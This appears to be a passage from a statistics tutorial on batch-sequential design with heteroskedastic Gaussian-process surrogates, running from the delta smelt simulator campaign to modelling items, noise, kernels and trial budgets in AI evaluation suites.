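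These lists resemble a suite, but their candidates have natural coordinates, which a suite's items lack. Every test also had fewer runs than candidates, whereas an evaluator can usually run every item at least once, and every further trial is then a repeat. The criterion averages the variances of the individual predictions, so it suits an evaluator who wants to know each item's own success rate. It may divide trials differently from a design for the suite's average score.

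## Choosing a whole batch that favours replicates

Choosing runs one at a time stops being practical when each run takes hours. For example, ecologists built a simulator to study why the population of delta smelt, a small fish that lives only in the San Francisco Estuary, has generally declined since about 1980. It follows about 450,000 individual fish through ten years of feeding, growth, migration and death, and outputs the population's average yearly growth rate. In *Batch-sequential design and heteroskedastic surrogate modeling for delta smelt conservation*, Zhang, Gramacy and colleagues (2020) planned about 2,000 runs to fit a surrogate. Each run takes about six hours, so doing them one after another would have taken more than 500 days.

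The researchers' computing cluster had 24 processor cores on each node. A node could complete 24 runs in the time of one, but only if the researchers chose all 24 before seeing any results. A pilot with five runs at each of 96 inputs showed that the noise varied sharply, especially with the death rate of juvenile fish. The researchers therefore needed a way to choose 24 runs together that would still repeat inputs where the noise was high.

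(Some authors use the word differently. In Lyu and Ludkovski (2020), in *Adaptive Batching for Gaussian Process Surrogates*, "batching" means choosing how many replicates to run at an input.)

### Valuing the batch as a whole

Runs in the same batch can provide overlapping information, so it doesn't work to score each possible next run separately by how much it would lower IMSPE (the surrogate's total remaining uncertainty about $f$) and take the 24 best.

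In the two-input example, one more run would lower IMSPE by 0.104 at input 2 and by only 0.028 at input 1. The shortcut would therefore put all 24 runs at input 2, which lowers IMSPE from 0.511 to 0.278. The best split, 17 runs at input 1 and 7 at input 2, lowers it to 0.156. After a few runs at input 2, the analyst knows its mean well, so most of the remaining uncertainty is at input 1.

To account for the overlap, the analyst has to calculate the fall in IMSPE for the whole batch. Let $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_M$ be the inputs of $M$ new runs, and let $c_n$ again be the covariance that remains after the runs so far. The fall is

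$$\Delta(\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_M) = \operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}G), \qquad G_{ij} = \int c_n(\tilde x_i,x)\,c_n(x,\tilde x_j)\,dx,$$

where $H$ is the covariance matrix of the $M$ new outputs. Its off-diagonal entries are $c_n(\tilde x_i,\tilde x_j)$, and its diagonal entries also include the noise $r(\tilde x_i)$. With $M=1$, this is the formula for a single run. With more runs, inverting $H$ stops the formula from counting shared information twice.

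Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent formula that reuses the inverse matrix from the existing runs. For 1,000 existing inputs and a batch of 24, the formula takes on the order of 25 million operations, compared with about a billion for inverting the enlarged matrix from scratch. The saving matters because the search for a good batch evaluates the formula hundreds of times.

### Moving all the points together

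A batch of $M$ runs with $d$ inputs has $Md$ coordinates to choose. In the smelt study, seven inputs varied freely, so each batch had 168 coordinates. The search starts with $M$ points spread over the input space and moves all of them at once in the direction that lowers IMSPE fastest. Zhang and colleagues derived exact formulas for this direction and used L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that keeps every coordinate within its allowed range.

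During the search, the covariance terms push new points away from each other and from existing inputs, which fills gaps, but the noise terms can pull points together in noisy regions. In an example with two input variables and a batch of 20 points, many of the points in the quiet region spread out, while some of those near the noisy corner moved towards each other.

The search can easily end in a poor local optimum. Even for a single new run, the number of local optima grows in proportion to the number of existing inputs, and larger batches make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the search from several starting sets. They also tried particle swarm optimisation, which explores more widely without gradients, and found consistent but minor improvements.

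### Merging near-repeats

A numerical optimiser almost never produces an exact repeat on its own, except at the edge of the input space. It stops once further steps make very little difference, so two points moving towards the same place end up with slightly different coordinates.

Near-repeats are almost as good as repeats for estimating the mean, but they give no direct measurement of the noise. They also slow fitting, since each one counts as a distinct input.

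When choosing one run at a time, Binois and colleagues accept a repeat if the optimiser's best new point is within about a millionth of it, in distance or in relative IMSPE. Zhang and colleagues judged the lookahead in that method unmanageable for large batches. They also rejected a fixed merging distance, because it amounts to imposing a grid on the input space and makes no direct use of IMSPE. Their alternative, *backtracking*, works on the finished batch:

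1. Record the IMSPE of the batch as the optimiser left it.
2. Find the new point that is closest to another new point or to an existing input.
3. Merge the pair. Two new points move to the midpoint between them. If one of the pair is an existing input, the new point moves onto it, since past runs can't move.
4. Record the IMSPE again and return to step 2, until no new inputs are left.

For a batch of 24, this gives 25 versions, with between 0 and 24 merges. The version with the lowest IMSPE usually has few merges, because the optimiser has already placed the points to minimise IMSPE. But a merge that raises IMSPE only slightly is still worthwhile because it gives information about the noise and saves time. Most commonly, IMSPE stays almost flat over the first few merges and then climbs.

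To find where IMSPE starts to climb, Zhang and colleagues plot it against the number of merges and fit a two-segment regression for every possible break point, with a constant on the left and a fourth-degree polynomial on the right. They choose the break point with the smallest squared error. If the right segment lies entirely below the left, merging has produced a better solution than the optimiser did, and they take the version with the lowest IMSPE in that segment.

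This rule favours replicates, partly by design. In one of the paper's examples, the version without merges had the lowest IMSPE, but the regression still put the break partway along the curve. In another, the rule correctly chose no merges. The rule depends only on the shape of the curve and sets no limit on how far IMSPE may rise. An analyst who cares mainly about the mean could add a limit, for instance by rejecting any version whose IMSPE is more than 1% above the lowest.

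### Tests against one-at-a-time design

Zhang and colleagues compared their batches with the sequential method of Binois and colleagues, which refits the surrogate after every run. They did not expect to beat it and wanted only to come close with far fewer refits. Three of the tests had this form:

| Test | Inputs | Starting runs | Batches of 24 | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic surface | 2 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
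| Ocean oxygen simulator | 4 | 200 | 10 | 30 |
| Inventory simulator | 8 | about 500 | 63 | 30 |

The synthetic surface has the same shape in two opposite corners, but one corner is very noisy and the other almost noise-free. Sequential design, batches with merging and batches without merging predicted the mean about equally well. Merging produced more replicates and faster fits and, after the third batch, a better joint score for mean and variance. From the fourth batch on, the merged batches also had more replicates and better scores than the sequential designs. The extra replicates probably improved the noise estimates, whose accuracy IMSPE does not measure.

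On the ocean simulator, all three methods were again about equally accurate, but here the sequential method made the most replicates and had the fastest fits. Merging still produced more replicates than leaving the batches alone. The merging rule therefore favours replicates compared with the optimiser's own solution, but merged batches can still contain fewer than a sequential design with lookahead.

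The inventory simulator is the extreme case. After about 2,000 runs, the batch designs had 1,610 distinct inputs on average, compared with 1,086 for the sequential method under the Adapt rule. The designs started with 100 inputs and added 1,512 runs in 63 batches, so they could have had at most 1,612 distinct inputs, and only about two of the new runs were repeats. In eight dimensions, points chosen to fill gaps are usually far apart, so even the first merge may have raised IMSPE noticeably.

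This simulator suits designs with few repeats, since the sequential variant with the fewest repeats had also been among the best. At first the batch designs predicted the mean worse than most sequential variants, but they finished in the middle of the eight. On the joint score they started first and finished third. The result supports choosing runs in batches, but it provides almost no evidence about backtracking, which hardly ever took effect.

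### The smelt campaign

The full campaign began with 960 runs, five at each of 192 spread-out inputs. Zhang and colleagues then added 44 batches of 24, for a total of 2,016 runs. Of the 1,056 runs in the batches, 204 (19%) were replicates. Inputs with four to six runs were generally more common where the estimated noise was high.

The campaign took about 55 days. Choosing the 1,056 runs after the initial 960 one at a time would have taken about 264 days, almost five times as long, plus any time spent waiting for the cluster. The figure of more than 500 days for running everything in sequence overstates what batching saved, because it includes the 960 initial runs. Those did not depend on earlier results, so they could have run in parallel under any method.

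At six hours each, the 44 batches needed only 11 of the 55 days for simulation. Most of the remaining time went on waiting in the cluster's queue, refitting the surrogate and dealing with failures. At least one batch overran its ten-hour limit, and the researchers had to rerun the failed simulations by hand. They then requested 14 hours per batch, which meant longer waits.

In the fitted surrogate, the juvenile death rate and a parameter for how well juveniles feed had the largest effects on population growth. Above a daily juvenile death rate of about 0.025, the simulated population almost always died out within the ten years. Between about 0.018 and 0.022, the outcome was much less certain.

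Zhang and colleagues had time and computing allocation for only one campaign, and they ran no rival design beside it. The campaign shows that the method works on a real cluster, but not that another choice of 2,016 runs would have produced a worse surrogate. The evidence on accuracy comes from the benchmarks. The surrogate's intervals were narrower than in the pilot, even with more inputs varying, but it also had more than four times as many runs. The researchers found that the batch runs were closer to each other and to existing inputs than a purely space-filling design would have placed them, so the method was doing something different from spreading runs evenly.

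### What a batch gives up

The analyst can't revise the noise variances or the kernel parameters while a batch is running. If the surrogate's noise estimate is wrong somewhere, the error affects all 24 choices before any result can correct it. The smelt campaign allowed 44 updates after the initial runs, whereas a sequential design would have allowed 1,056.

Input 2 in the example shows how much harm this can do. It has only one run, so its noise variance of 0.25 would in practice be a guess based on the surrogate. Suppose the true value is 4, the same as at input 1. The batch of 17 and 7 runs would then leave an IMSPE of 0.383, while a roughly even split would leave 0.355, so a sixteenfold error in the variance raises the final IMSPE by only 8%. An analyst choosing runs one at a time would have made the first three at input 2, and could have seen from the scatter of the results that the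 variance estimate was too low before placing the other 21.

The loss can be larger if the kernel's parameters are also wrong. Binois and colleagues cite evidence that sequential design can do much better than a design fixed in advance with poorly chosen parameters, and no worse than one fixed with ideal parameters. The risk is greatest at the start, when the surrogate has little data. Starting with several runs at each of many spread-out inputs, as in the smelt campaign, reduces this risk.

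Zhang and colleagues used batches of 24 in all their performance tests, to match the cluster's nodes, so their published results don't show how accuracy changes with batch size. They suggest studying the trade-off between batch size and queueing time, but warn that this would require a large separate experiment. They also mention keeping a longer, prioritised list of runs, so that the cluster can start the next ones whenever cores become free. The runs still waiting could then be reordered after each new result.

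### When the candidates are a finite list

Much of the algorithm is needed only because the input space is continuous. An analyst choosing from a fixed list, such as the items in an evaluation suite, doesn't need the gradient search, the merging or the two-segment regression. Picking the same candidate twice already gives an exact replicate.

A greedy search is enough to build the batch. At each step, the analyst calculates $\Delta_j$, the fall in IMSPE from one more run of candidate $j$, for every candidate. This is the single-run formula with a sum over the list in place of the integral. She adds the candidate with the largest $\Delta_j$ to the batch and updates the remaining covariances, $c$:

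$$c(i,k) \;\leftarrow\; c(i,k) - \frac{c(i,j)\,c(j,k)}{c(j,j)+r_j}.$$

She then repeats both steps until the batch is full. For 500 candidates and a batch of 24, the updates change about six million numbers in total, which takes a computer very little time.

In the two-input example, the greedy search puts the first three runs at input 2 and the fourth at input 1. After 24 runs it has placed 17 at input 1 and 7 at input 2, which is the best of all 25 possible splits. Greedy search doesn't always find the best batch. Binois and colleagues note that it can come close under certain conditions, but the theory assumes a known kernel and constant noise. One check that takes little compute is to move single runs from one candidate to another and see whether IMSPE falls.

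*Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators* (2026), a survey, also describes this approach for continuous inputs, as a way to avoid optimising all the points jointly, which scales poorly with the number of inputs and the batch size. Zhang and colleagues considered a version that fills in invented outputs for runs already chosen but not yet made. They rejected it because high noise would require many invented replicates, and because it replaces a joint optimisation with a greedy one. The first objection doesn't apply to the search above, which needs no invented outputs because IMSPE doesn't depend on the outputs when the parameters are held fixed.

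Placeholder outputs for runs not yet done can do harm when the criterion depends on them. *Batch Sequential Experimental Design for Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models* (Sürer, 2025) presents a method that chooses batches to find the parameter values that make a simulator match real data. Filling in the expected results of planned replicates made the estimates worse as the batch grew, so the method leaves the predicted mean unchanged when it allocates replicates.

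Sürer's method also uses a finite list for new inputs, generating candidates and picking from them greedily. But each batch is either all repeats or all new inputs, because mixing them would require a rule for the proportions. In a batch of repeats, a square-root formula sets the ideal total number of runs for each input. Inputs that already have more runs than their ideal total get none, and the others share the batch in proportion to their ideal totals. With IMSPE and a finite list, an analyst can mix repeats and new inputs in one batch, because $\Delta_j$ puts both on the same scale.

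Existing software covers most of this. The hetGP package's search function, documented in the manual page *IMSPE optimization*, can take a discrete set of candidates. Without one, it searches the continuous space, by default from 20 starting points. It chooses one run at a time, so an analyst who wants a batch has to call it repeatedly and add each choice to the design between calls, without refitting the parameters. For a suite, she also needs a kernel that gives the covariance between any two items.

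## Representing evaluation items in a surrogate

A simulator surrogate needs a noise model and a kernel. For an evaluation suite, the noise model is harder to specify because most items return only a pass or a fail, and the kernel is harder because items have no natural coordinates.

### When the mean fixes the noise

A pass/fail trial has variance $p(1-p)$, so an item's mean score determines its noise variance, and the second Gaussian process in hetGP adds no information.

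Replicates also tell her less than they do for a simulator. With normal noise, the average of the replicates and their scatter are independent, so she learns about the mean from one and about the noise from the other. If a pass/fail item averages $\bar y$ over $a$ trials, its sample variance is always

$$\hat r = \frac{a}{a-1}\,\bar y\,(1-\bar y).$$

Four passes in five trials give 0.2 for every item, so the scatter adds nothing to the count of passes.

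Using these sample variances can give lucky results more weight than unlucky ones. An item with a 90% pass rate passes all five trials 59% of the time, and stochastic kriging would then treat the average of 100% as exact because the sample variance is zero. If the item passes only four times, the estimated variance of its average is 0.04, more than twice the true 0.018, so the low average gets too little weight. hetGP reduces this problem by smoothing the variances across items, but its likelihood still treats the scatter among an item's trials as evidence about the noise, separate from the mean. It can also pair a mean of 0.95 with a noise variance of 0.2, when the variance at that mean must be 0.0475.

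### Models for counts of passes

The simplest alternative is a *beta-binomial* model for each item. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each item's pass rate a Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) prior. After $s$ passes in $n$ trials, the distribution of the pass rate is Beta($\alpha+s$, $\beta+n-s$). With a uniform prior ($\alpha=\beta=1$), five passes in five trials give an estimate of 86% with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the pass rate remains uncertain even after a short run of passes.

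One example is an agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulation. It failed four of 15 tasks in a single run. In 15 further attempts at each task, it solved two of those four at least ten times each.

The prior matters when trials are few. Pass rates in many suites cluster near 0 and 1, and a Beta(0.8, 0.2) prior would reflect that for a model that averages 80%. Five passes in five trials would then give an estimate of 97%, instead of the 86% given by a uniform prior. The analyst can estimate such a prior from the whole suite by treating the items' pass rates as draws from one distribution of difficulty, as *Beyond the Singular* (2025) does. Each item's estimate then uses information from the whole suite, but the method does not treat any items as more similar to each other than to the rest.

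To let some items share more information than others, she can put a Gaussian process on the *log-odds* of passing:

$$s_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, p_i), \qquad \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = f_i, \qquad f \sim \text{Gaussian process}.$$

Log-odds of 0, 2.2 and 4.6 correspond to pass rates of 50%, 90% and 99%. Predicted pass rates stay between 0% and 100%, and the mean determines the noise.

The cost is that the exact formulas for the prediction and its variance no longer apply. A common substitute, the Laplace approximation, fits a bell curve around the most probable values of $f$. In that approximation, $n_i$ trials of an item act like one normal observation of $f_i$ with variance

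$$\frac{1}{n_i\,p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

With ten trials, the approximate variance of an item's estimated log-odds is 0.4 at a pass rate of 50%, 1.1 at 90% and 10.1 at 99%. The noisiest items on this scale are the ones that almost always pass or almost always fail, the reverse of the order on the pass-rate scale. An analyst who minimised IMSPE in log-odds could therefore use many trials to distinguish 99% from 99.5%. If she wants accurate pass rates, she has to convert the uncertainty back to that scale first. She also can't calculate exactly how much a planned trial will reduce IMSPE, because that now depends on the unknown $p_i$.

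Two groups tried the log-odds model on AI benchmarks and went back to treating passes and fails as normally distributed. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's average score on a benchmark from about 1% of its items. The log-odds model, fitted with a Laplace approximation, had an error of 16.5 percentage points on StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no reasoning questions) and 5.2 points on SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). An ordinary Gaussian process on text features, tuned on earlier models' results, had errors of 2.2 and 1.7 points. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) also found that a log-odds version was slower and less accurate on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

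These results provide little evidence about the case that matters most here, the pass rates of individual items over repeated trials. Both groups used a single result per item and estimated only the benchmark average, where errors on individual items can cancel. They also had to approximate the log-odds model, and Huang and colleagues say it needs more work before anyone can draw firm conclusions. The binomial likelihood is still the safer choice for individual pass rates, especially those near 0 or 1.

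### Where hetGP still fits

hetGP remains suitable when the mean leaves the noise open. A graded score between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ can have any variance from 0 up to $m(1-m)$, and only a pass/fail score always reaches the maximum. Two items that both average 0.5 could therefore have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.4, and a noise process can learn the difference.

Token counts, run times and costs are positive and often have a long upper tail, so it usually makes sense to model their logarithms. If the spread is roughly proportional to the mean, taking logs makes the noise nearly constant, and a constant-noise surrogate may be enough.

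The normal approximation to an item's average over pass/fail trials is adequate once the item has about ten expected passes and ten expected failures, which takes 20 trials at a pass rate of 50%, 100 at 90% and 1,000 at 99%. The noise variance is still $p(1-p)/n$. The analyst can add that value to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, using a slightly smoothed estimate of $p$, and skip the second Gaussian process.

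Scores on a short scale, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 5, fall in between. Kher and colleagues model the probability of each rating directly. In their test with a model as judge, the 90% intervals contained the true value in 98 to 100% of runs, so they were somewhat too wide.

### Variation between sessions and judges

The $p(1-p)$ rule holds for any single result that can only be 0 or 1, whatever caused it. If every trial has its own random judge and session, the rule still applies, with $p$ averaged over all of them. Kher and colleagues note that $p$ then describes the whole evaluation pipeline, not just the model.

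The rule fails for averages when trials share a session. Suppose item $i$'s pass rate changes from session to session, with mean $p_i$ and variance $\sigma_{s,i}^2$. The average of $n$ trials in one session then has variance

$$\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_{s,i}^2.$$

For an item with a mean pass rate of 50% that typically shifts by 10 points between sessions, the pass rate measured from ten trials in one session has a variance of 0.034, instead of 0.025 under the binomial rule. With a hundred trials, the variance is 0.0124 instead of 0.0025, almost five times as large. The scatter among trials within the session doesn't reveal this extra variance, because it averages 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 that the rule predicts.

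Two items with the same mean can have different $\sigma_{s,i}^2$, for example because only one of them depends on a live website. The mean then no longer determines the noise, and hetGP becomes useful again. The analyst would treat each session's average as one run and further sessions as replicates, but she would need a lot of data. With five sessions of ten trials, the variance between sessions in the example would be about 1.36 times what the rule predicts, and a single item can easily reach that ratio by chance. Across 200 items whose pass rates shift independently, the standard error of the average ratio is only about 0.05, so she could detect the extra variation in the suite with much less data than she would need to estimate it for each item.

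A judge who grades all the trials of an item has the same effect as a session.

### Coordinates for items

A kernel needs a measure of similarity between items. The main options are to base it on the items' wording, earlier models' results on the same items, or topic labels. Besides ProEval and BayesAME, two studies are relevant. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) fits a Gaussian process to a model's scores on 78 mathematical skills. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) groups similar prompts and estimates one success rate per group.

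| Study | Model | Noise | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Gaussian process on item scores | The same for every item | One per item |
| Cordero Encinar and colleagues | Gaussian process on groups of items with identical earlier results | Larger for items in larger groups | One per item |
| Afkanpour and colleagues | Gaussian process on average scores for skills | The same for every skill | One per task, with about 109 tasks per skill |
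| Llewellyn and colleagues | Beta-binomial, one pass rate per group of prompts | Fixed by the group's pass rate | 25 per prompt |

None of the three Gaussian process studies estimates noise from repeated trials, and the one study with repeated trials has no Gaussian process. **There appears to be no published study that fits hetGP to AI evaluation results.**

### Earlier models' results

Huang and colleagues build their most accurate kernel from a table of earlier models' scores on the same items, without using the items' text. The prior mean for an item is the average of those scores, and the covariance between two items is their sample covariance across the models. Suppose that, out of four earlier models, only models 1 and 2 passed item A. Item A then has covariance 1/3 with another item that only models 1 and 2 passed, −1/3 with an item that only models 3 and 4 passed, and 0 with an item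 that only models 1 and 3 passed.

They tested the kernel on nine benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and safety judgments, using 7 to 20 items from each. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average error across the nine was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the plain average of randomly chosen items. They report that, on four of the benchmarks, random sampling and other methods needed 8 to 65 times as many items to come within one point of the full score.

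The kernel is restrictive, however. With $K$ earlier models, the sample covariance matrix has rank at most $K-1$, so the new model's differences from the average must be a linear combination of the earlier models' differences from it. Huang and colleagues had 16 models in all, so a new model would have 15 earlier ones and could vary in at most 14 independent directions across the 1,319 maths problems in one of the benchmarks. After about 14 well-chosen items with little noise, the surrogate would have almost no uncertainty left about any of the others. An item that every earlier model passed has a prior variance of zero, so the surrogate would still predict a pass even after the new model failed it.

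The kernel can therefore work poorly for unusual models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which behaves differently from most of the other models, it did worse than random sampling on four of seven benchmarks. To avoid such cases, Huang and colleagues use only earlier models with similar results on other benchmarks, and make no estimate if there are fewer than three such models.

BayesAME uses earlier results more cautiously. Its kernel is

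$$k(i,j) = \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{K}\,\lVert\phi_i-\phi_j\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\phi_i$ lists the $K$ earlier models' scores on item $i$. For pass/fail scores, $\lVert\phi_i-\phi_j\rVert^2/K$ is simply the share of earlier models that passed one of the two items and failed the other. If $\beta = 5$, items on which 10% of the models disagree have a correlation of 0.61, and items on which half disagree have a correlation of 0.08. Every item has the same prior variance $\alpha$, so even an item that all earlier models passed can produce a surprise.

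Cordero Encinar and colleagues compared the methods on seven benchmarks. They used an error score, where lower is better, that covers every sample size and gives larger samples more weight. On GPQA with pass/fail scores, BayesAME scored 62, the plain average of random items 76 and ProEval 96. In a harder version, the new models were the ten best available and the earlier models were clearly weaker. BayesAME then scored 69, the plain average 82 and ProEval 418.

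This doesn't contradict the results of Huang and colleagues. A strong prior helps most when there are only a dozen results, and the error score used by Cordero Encinar and colleagues mostly reflects performance with many more. They also ran ProEval without its rule for refusing to make an estimate. But anyone testing a new frontier model usually faces the harder version, so it deserves more weight.

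Most of BayesAME's gain comes from the surrogate rather than from how items are chosen. On BIG-Bench Hard, the plain average of random items scored 50. Applying the surrogate to randomly chosen items lowered the score to 36, and also using it to choose the items lowered the score to 32.

Neither method can replace a noise model. In BayesAME, an item's noise variance depends on how many other items have exactly the same earlier results, and Cordero Encinar and colleagues set its base value in advance. If nearly every item has a unique pattern of earlier results, that value is 0.0001, so the surrogate treats a single pass or fail as almost exact. Once every item has a result, the reported uncertainty is zero. This is reasonable for scores calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, because those scores hardly change between trials. But an agent's score from a single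 run of a 500-item suite still has a standard error of 1.1 points if the mean within-item variance is 0.06.

### Wording and topic labels

New items have no earlier results, but they always have text. A language model can convert this text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. An analyst can then apply an ordinary kernel to the distance between two embeddings.

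Embeddings mostly capture subject matter, which may have little to do with difficulty, so similarly worded items can have different failure rates. "What is 17 × 24?" and "What is 17,384 × 24,951?" are almost the same question, but the second is much harder without a calculator. Of two bug reports about the same software library, one may need a one-line fix and the other a week's redesign. Conversely, a model can fail both a chemistry question and a legal question because each needs a long chain of steps.

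Results from Huang and colleagues support this. When they replaced earlier scores with embeddings, the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 1.5 to 10.6 points, worse than the 6.7 for random sampling. Tuning the embeddings on earlier models' results lowered the error to 7.3. These averages are rough because each uses only one small selection of items per benchmark. Another version, meant for new benchmarks, used untuned embeddings and beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks, but its error was 26 points on a set of safety ratings and averaged 7.1 overall. Cordero Encinar and colleagues added prompt embeddings to earlier results and found no real improvement.

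Averaging the question's embedding with an embedding of the model's own reasoning helped more. It lowered the error on six of seven benchmarks, though only barely on one of the six. But the analyst has to run the model on the item to get the reasoning, so the averaged embedding is useful only when grading an answer costs much more than producing it, as it does with human graders.

Afkanpour and colleagues are more optimistic about embeddings. They had a language model write 8,529 mathematics problems for 78 skills, such as factoring expressions, and embedded each skill's name, area and description. After they compressed the embeddings to two dimensions, skills from the same area lay close together. They fitted a Gaussian process to the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini on some of the skills and predicted its scores on 39 others, with an error that fell as they added skills. Choosing the skill that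 most reduced the total variance, much as IMSPE does, lowered the uncertainty faster than choosing the skill with the highest variance, although the errors were similar. They did not compare the predictions with a simple average over the skills already tested, so the experiment doesn't show how much the embeddings contributed.

Their setup is still close to a simulator's, because each skill is an input and each new problem is another run at that input. The noise also differs between skills in a known way. With 109 independent problems, the standard error of a skill's score is 4.8 points at an average of 50% and 2.1 points at 95%. Both errors would be somewhat larger in practice, because many problems within a skill resembled one another. Their Gaussian process nevertheless uses one noise variance for all skills.

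The best evidence for wording comes from Llewellyn and colleagues, who used prompts from Garak, a scanner for security weaknesses in language models. The prompts cover four types of attack, with 36 to 64 prompts each. One type asks a model to repeat a word forever, and another tries to get it to recommend software packages that don't exist. They ran every prompt 25 times on two small language models and grouped the prompts by embedding, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Grouping reduced the error on held-out prompts by 4% to 73% compared with statistical models that ignored the groups.

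But the researchers split the data so that each part contained prompts from every group. A held-out prompt therefore usually closely resembled some of the prompts used for fitting, often ones from the same template. The result shows that near-copies behave alike, not that embeddings can predict results on a new kind of prompt. Simple word counts worked about as well as embeddings from a neural network, which also suggests that the predictions relied mostly on shared phrasing.

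Llewellyn and colleagues also compared the embedding groups with groups that people had labelled by hand. The hand-labelled groups predicted better for three of the four attack types on both models, though sometimes only slightly. The embedding groups predicted better for the fourth. A Gaussian process can easily use labels by giving two items a fixed positive covariance if they share a label and zero covariance otherwise.

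Their model assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, which can be checked using the repeated trials. If every prompt in a group has a true rate of 50%, the observed rates over 25 trials should have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A much larger spread means that the prompts differ. The model also gives every group equal weight, which changes the quantity it estimates. For one attack on one model, the estimated success rate fell from 31% to about 26%, partly because large groups of similar prompts no longer dominated the average. An equally weighted average of groups may suit a claim about kinds of attack, but it is a different quantity from the fixed-suite mean.

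### Testing a kernel on held-out items

A wrong kernel can make predictions worse than simply using the overall mean. Suppose two items have prior variance 1 and the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.8. If the first item's value is known exactly, the surrogate's variance for the second is 0.36. But if the items are in fact unrelated, the expected squared error of its prediction is 1.64, compared with 1 for predicting the overall mean.

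She can test a kernel with a pilot that has at least two trials per item. She sets aside some of the items with all their trials, fits the surrogate to the rest and predicts the average score of each item she left out. Even perfect predictions would miss these averages by the trial noise, so she subtracts that from the mean squared error $D$. The share of the between-item variance that the kernel predicts is then

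$$1 - \frac{D - \hat\sigma_w^2/R}{\hat\sigma_b^2}.$$

With $\hat\sigma_b^2 = 0.17$, $\hat\sigma_w^2 = 0.06$ and five trials per item, predicting the overall mean for every item gives $D = 0.182$ and a share of zero. If the kernel lowers $D$ to 0.097, the share is one half. She can also check the coordinates by shuffling them among the items and refitting many times. If the real coordinates predict no better than shuffled ones, she should drop them.

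The evaluator should split the data to match how she will use the surrogate. If new items will be variations on old ones, a random split is fine. If they will cover new subjects, she should hold out whole topics or groups of near-copies. If she uses earlier models' results as coordinates, she should also test the surrogate on a model stronger than all of them.

Even a good kernel barely improves the pass-rate estimate for an item that already has several trials. The table uses the same variances and shows the expected squared error when an item's pass rate is estimated by the best weighted average of the prediction and the item's own results.

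| Trials of the item | Predicting from the overall mean | With a kernel that predicts half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.0112 | 0.0105 |

The kernel halves the error for an untried item but lowers it by only 6% once the item has had five trials. It is therefore most useful for suites that are too expensive to run in full, the problem that ProEval and BayesAME address. An evaluator who can run every item several times loses little accuracy by treating the items as unrelated draws from one distribution.

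### Settings as inputs

Temperature, token budget and time limit are numerical inputs. An evaluator can test any temperature between 0.4 and 0.6, such as 0.5. Methods for simulators assume inputs of this kind. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations*, for instance, defines an input as a point in a numerical space and assumes that the noise changes smoothly across that space.

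Modeling the whole suite's score as a function of the settings is the closest match to modeling a simulator's output. One run evaluates the full suite at a chosen temperature and token budget, and a replicate repeats the run at the same settings. With hundreds of items, the score is approximately normally distributed even if each item is scored pass/fail.

A suite's average score does not determine its noise, so the noise process here can model variation that the average doesn't capture. If a model averages 50% on 500 items, the standard error of one pass is zero if it always passes the same half, and 2.2 percentage points if every item is a coin flip. Temperature can shift a model towards either extreme, as it did in Wang's results on code reasoning. The evaluator can estimate the noise at each setting from the item-level results of two or more passes.

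If she also wants to know how individual items respond to the settings, she can combine a shared curve with a separate deviation for each item:

$$k\big((i,s),(j,s')\big) = k_0(s,s') + \mathbb{1}[i=j]\,k_1(s,s').$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are settings, and $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if both trials use the same item and 0 otherwise. Trials of different items share information only through the common curve $k_0$, so the items need no coordinates. For pass/fail results, this kernel should apply to the log-odds of passing, with a binomial likelihood.

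An item's pass rate can still change sharply with the token budget. An agent that needs 40,000 tokens for a task will almost always fail with 30,000 and may usually pass with 50,000. Near a step like this, hetGP can model signal as noise, as it did with the jump in the sine curve. Averaging over many items with different token requirements smooths out the steps, which is another reason to start with the suite's score. The logarithm of the token budget is usually a better input than the budget itself, since going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens is likely to matter more than going from 510,000 to 520,000.

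Other settings, such as agent software, prompt templates and tool sets, are categories with no numerical order, so designing a kernel for them is difficult in the same way as designing one for items. If there are only three or four versions to compare, the evaluator can give each one its own curve over the numerical settings and estimate from the data how similar the curves are.

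## Allocating trials across items, settings and costs

Dividing an evaluation budget among items treated as unrelated is an old problem in survey sampling, and it has an exact solution when the noise and cost of each item are known. Usually, though, the evaluator has to estimate the noise from a handful of passes and failures, and doing so carelessly can lose more than a good allocation gains.

### The rule for a suite's average score

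Let one trial of item $i$ have variance $v_i$ and cost $c_i$, and let the item get $n_i$ independent trials. The suite score is the plain average of the $N$ item averages, so every item counts equally however many trials it gets. The variance of the score and the budget are

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v_i}{n_i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i n_i = B.$$

One more unit of money spent on item $i$ buys $1/c_i$ trials and lowers the sum of the $v_i/n_i$ by about $v_i/(c_i n_i^2)$. As with simulator runs, the best split makes this rate the same for every item, which gives

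$$n_i = B\,\frac{\sqrt{v_i/c_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{v_j c_j}}.$$

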